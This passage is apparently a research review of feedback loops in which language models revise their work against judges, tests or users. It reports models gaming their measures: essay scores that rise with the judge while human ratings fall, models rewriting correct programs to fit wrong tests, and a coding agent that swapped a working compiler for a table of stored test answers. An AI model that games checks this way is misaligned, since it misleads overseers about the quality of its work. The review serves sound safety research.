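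Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from people's, more with three rounds than with one. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and people's was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that an author and judge with the same model and the same history are prone to the same shortcuts. This is plausible, but each setting had only 23 essays, so the test could have missed a real gap.

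GPT-4 was less affected. Its scores also exceeded the human ratings in the middle rounds, but the human ratings rose again in later rounds. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Optimizing for a score can also harm something the score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues cite a separate 2024 paper, *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking*, in which a model revised tweets to get more engagement and made them more toxic.

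### When revision itself does the damage

A draft can get worse over several revisions even if nobody is trying to raise a score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert pictures of tables into web-page code and revise each result seven times, using scores and lists of errors from a judge model. Because the correct code was known, Kim could measure each draft's accuracy on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

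Average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and hardly changed on 272 tables from more varied documents. Kim then repeated the loop without the judge's comments, giving the model only its last draft and a general instruction to improve it. On the 99 financial tables that went through both versions, accuracy fell by the same amount. The drop apparently came from the model introducing errors where its draft had been correct, and had little to do with the judge's comments. Telling the model to preserve the table's structure made severe drops rarer but did not improve the average.

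The judge was also poor at choosing among the drafts. Picking the best of each table's eight drafts would have raised accuracy on the financial tables by 0.019, but picking the one the judge scored highest gave a worse result than always keeping the first draft. The judge gave tied scores to 38% to 49% of pairs of different drafts, so its scores often provided no basis for a choice.

Other experiments also found that revision did not reliably improve models' answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people who reviewed their answers improved on all three tasks, but no language model improved consistently. When rating films from reviews, every model did worse the second time. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that repeated rewriting without a judge made answers longer, and that the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

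A fall in quality after several revisions is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking. The essay experiment is stronger evidence because the judge's scores rose while human scores fell, and because the same model gave less inflated scores outside the loop.

### Changing a correct program to satisfy a wrong test

Software tests can be wrong, even though they seem harder to fool than a judge of essays. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems with the expected outputs of two tests swapped, so that no program could pass either test honestly. The other tests were correct. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed, and it could revise the program up to eight times. The researchers measured real success with hidden tests that were all correct.

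All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revision than at the first attempt. GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit a wrong test and change it back when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse, although it improved with each round on the unaltered problems.

A few of the changes were crude special cases that returned the expected output for one input, but the most common error for most models was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong test made sense. Whether this counts as hacking is debatable. When a test contradicts a problem's description, a programmer may reasonably suspect that they misread the description, and in real projects the test is sometimes right. The models' mistake was to abandon a correct program too readily after a single failed test.

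Training can make this habit stronger or weaker. Chen and colleagues trained two models with eight billion parameters, first on single programs and then on transcripts of earlier attempts and test results. They cut each transcript off after some round, had the model write the next program, and rewarded it according to the hidden tests. In another version, they added transcripts in which the latest feedback came from a wrong test, while still rewarding programs that were really correct. They then counted the revisions that made a program pass a wrong test:

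| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | With faulty feedback added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

This count includes only programs that pass all the correct visible tests, so a model that programs better has more chances to appear in it. But Qwen3's success on the unaltered problems rose only from 47% to 57%, which cannot explain a nearly fourfold increase in the count. Ordinary training rewarded the model for acting on feedback that was always right, so it learned to rely on feedback.

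When trained with faulty feedback, Qwen3 raised its success rate on the altered problems from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, whereas its rate fell from 47.0% to 41.4% when trained without it. Training with faulty feedback also slightly lowered the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems with correct tests, perhaps because the model had become too likely to reject valid feedback. The method also needs correct hidden tests to provide the reward, so a developer whose only tests contain errors could not use it.

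### Coding agents that run for many steps

Correct tests can still be incomplete. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked in combination, as the written specification required. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the software.

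The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. It first wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because its visible score was higher, and discarded the working compiler. This is the same rare trick as in the draft-selection example, except that the agent arrived at it through revision.

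Deliberate tricks of this kind were uncommon. More often, the agents built features that worked individually but not in combination. A database program that passed every visible test passed only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records could not use columns that another feature had created.

An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in the paper measured the gap over time. Three models each spent 100 steps trying to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the program's speed when run alone, and the real goal was to train a whole AI model faster. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The gap can widen without the programs getting worse, if the visible gains continue and the real ones stop. In the 30-task study, the gap grew with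 more steps in some setups and stayed fairly flat in others.

The researchers also tried self-critique, in which the model reviews its history of changes and considers whether it is exploiting the visible score. The table gives the percentage of runs with a visible gain but no real one, on the graphics programs and on ten problems in designing algorithms:

| When the model reviewed its work | Graphics programs | Algorithms |
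|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each gain in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so chance may account for part of it. Reviewing every apparent gain worked best on the graphics programs and worst on the algorithms. Self-critique gives the model no new information about the real goal, and the search still favours whatever scores well.

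Adding visible tests of combined features also had mixed effects. It cut the gap for the database program from 35 points to 9 but raised the compiler's gap by 25 points.

### When the reader is still working out what they want

In all of these experiments, the goal stayed the same while the drafts changed, but a person reading drafts may not have a settled goal. Participants in *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of email writing, sometimes disliked a draft without knowing why, and worked out what they wanted by comparing alternatives. This resembles criteria drift among people who grade model output, except that the new criteria immediately shape the next draft.

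*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone". They find one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realise that they want an essay that is restrained but still revealing. Asking them at the start what tone they meant would not have helped, because they did not know yet.

Kim and colleagues represent a person's wishes as a tree that runs from general to specific. Someone who wants a poem about an animal might come to want a pet, and then a cat. At each turn the person can express only the wishes they have already discovered. A draft or question that touches on the next branch adds it to the list:

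wishes after the reply = wishes before it + any next branches the reply brought up.

If people's wishes develop like this, a low rating for a late draft may only mean that the person has become more specific. Ratings may also rise because the drafts have moved closer to what the person wanted, or because the person has come to want something more like the drafts. Independent raters using a rubric could determine whether the essays had improved, but for a person's own tone of voice, there may be no standard apart from what that person ends up wanting.

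Much then depends on whether the person discovers a wish or the assistant creates it. Kim and colleagues model an assistant that can only reveal wishes people were already inclined towards. They acknowledge that some people have no initial direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. They also cite research in which people found it hard to move away from a polished first draft.

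The study tested a model trained to offer varied options on writing tasks with 75 people. In the group that used it, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. If the three groups were of equal size, that is a difference of one person. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal of preference, which supports the assumption that wishes become more specific and seldom change direction. The rarity of reversals does not show where the wishes came from, because someone who settles on whatever the first draft suggested would never reverse either. A better test would give people with the same request different first drafts at random. If they were discovering wishes they already had, the first draft should make little difference to what they finally wanted.

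### When conversations become training data

An in-context feedback loop does not change the model's weights unless a developer trains on its transcripts. After that training, behavior that developed within single tasks can appear in the first draft of every new task.

Kim and colleagues built such training data from conversations with simulated users. At each turn, they sampled several replies and scored each by how many new user wishes it uncovered, with a penalty for length. They then trained the model to prefer the high-scoring replies. *Refine-n-Judge* builds chains of answers in which a judge model rated each revision better than the answer before it, and uses these chains for fine-tuning.

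In the draft-selection example, if errors are independent of everything in the draft, a model trained on the winning drafts cannot learn them and picks up only the better quality. It can learn a trick, however, because the trick is part of the text. With 64 drafts per prompt, the trick appears in 47% of the winners. A model that learned to imitate those winners perfectly would use it in 47% of its first drafts, up from 1%. Choosing the higher-scoring of just two drafts, which was harmless before this training, would then produce the trick 72% of the time, even though the score has not changed.

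Training on real conversations can create another problem if the first request is paired with the draft approved at the end. Suppose a developer pairs the request for a "unique tone" with the restrained essay the person finally accepted, and marks the earlier drafts as worse. The model would learn to write restrained essays for everyone who makes that request, including people who would have discovered they wanted something else. Later users would then see mostly restrained drafts, and some might settle on restraint because they had seen little else.

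Keeping the whole conversation in the prompt avoids some of this, because the model then learns what to write after a person has rejected two particular drafts. Chen and colleagues used transcripts in this form, but ordinary training on them still made the model rely too much on wrong tests. They could correct this because they had hidden tests that showed which programs worked. For a conversation about tone, a developer would need another check, such as asking people a week later whether they still prefer the draft they accepted.
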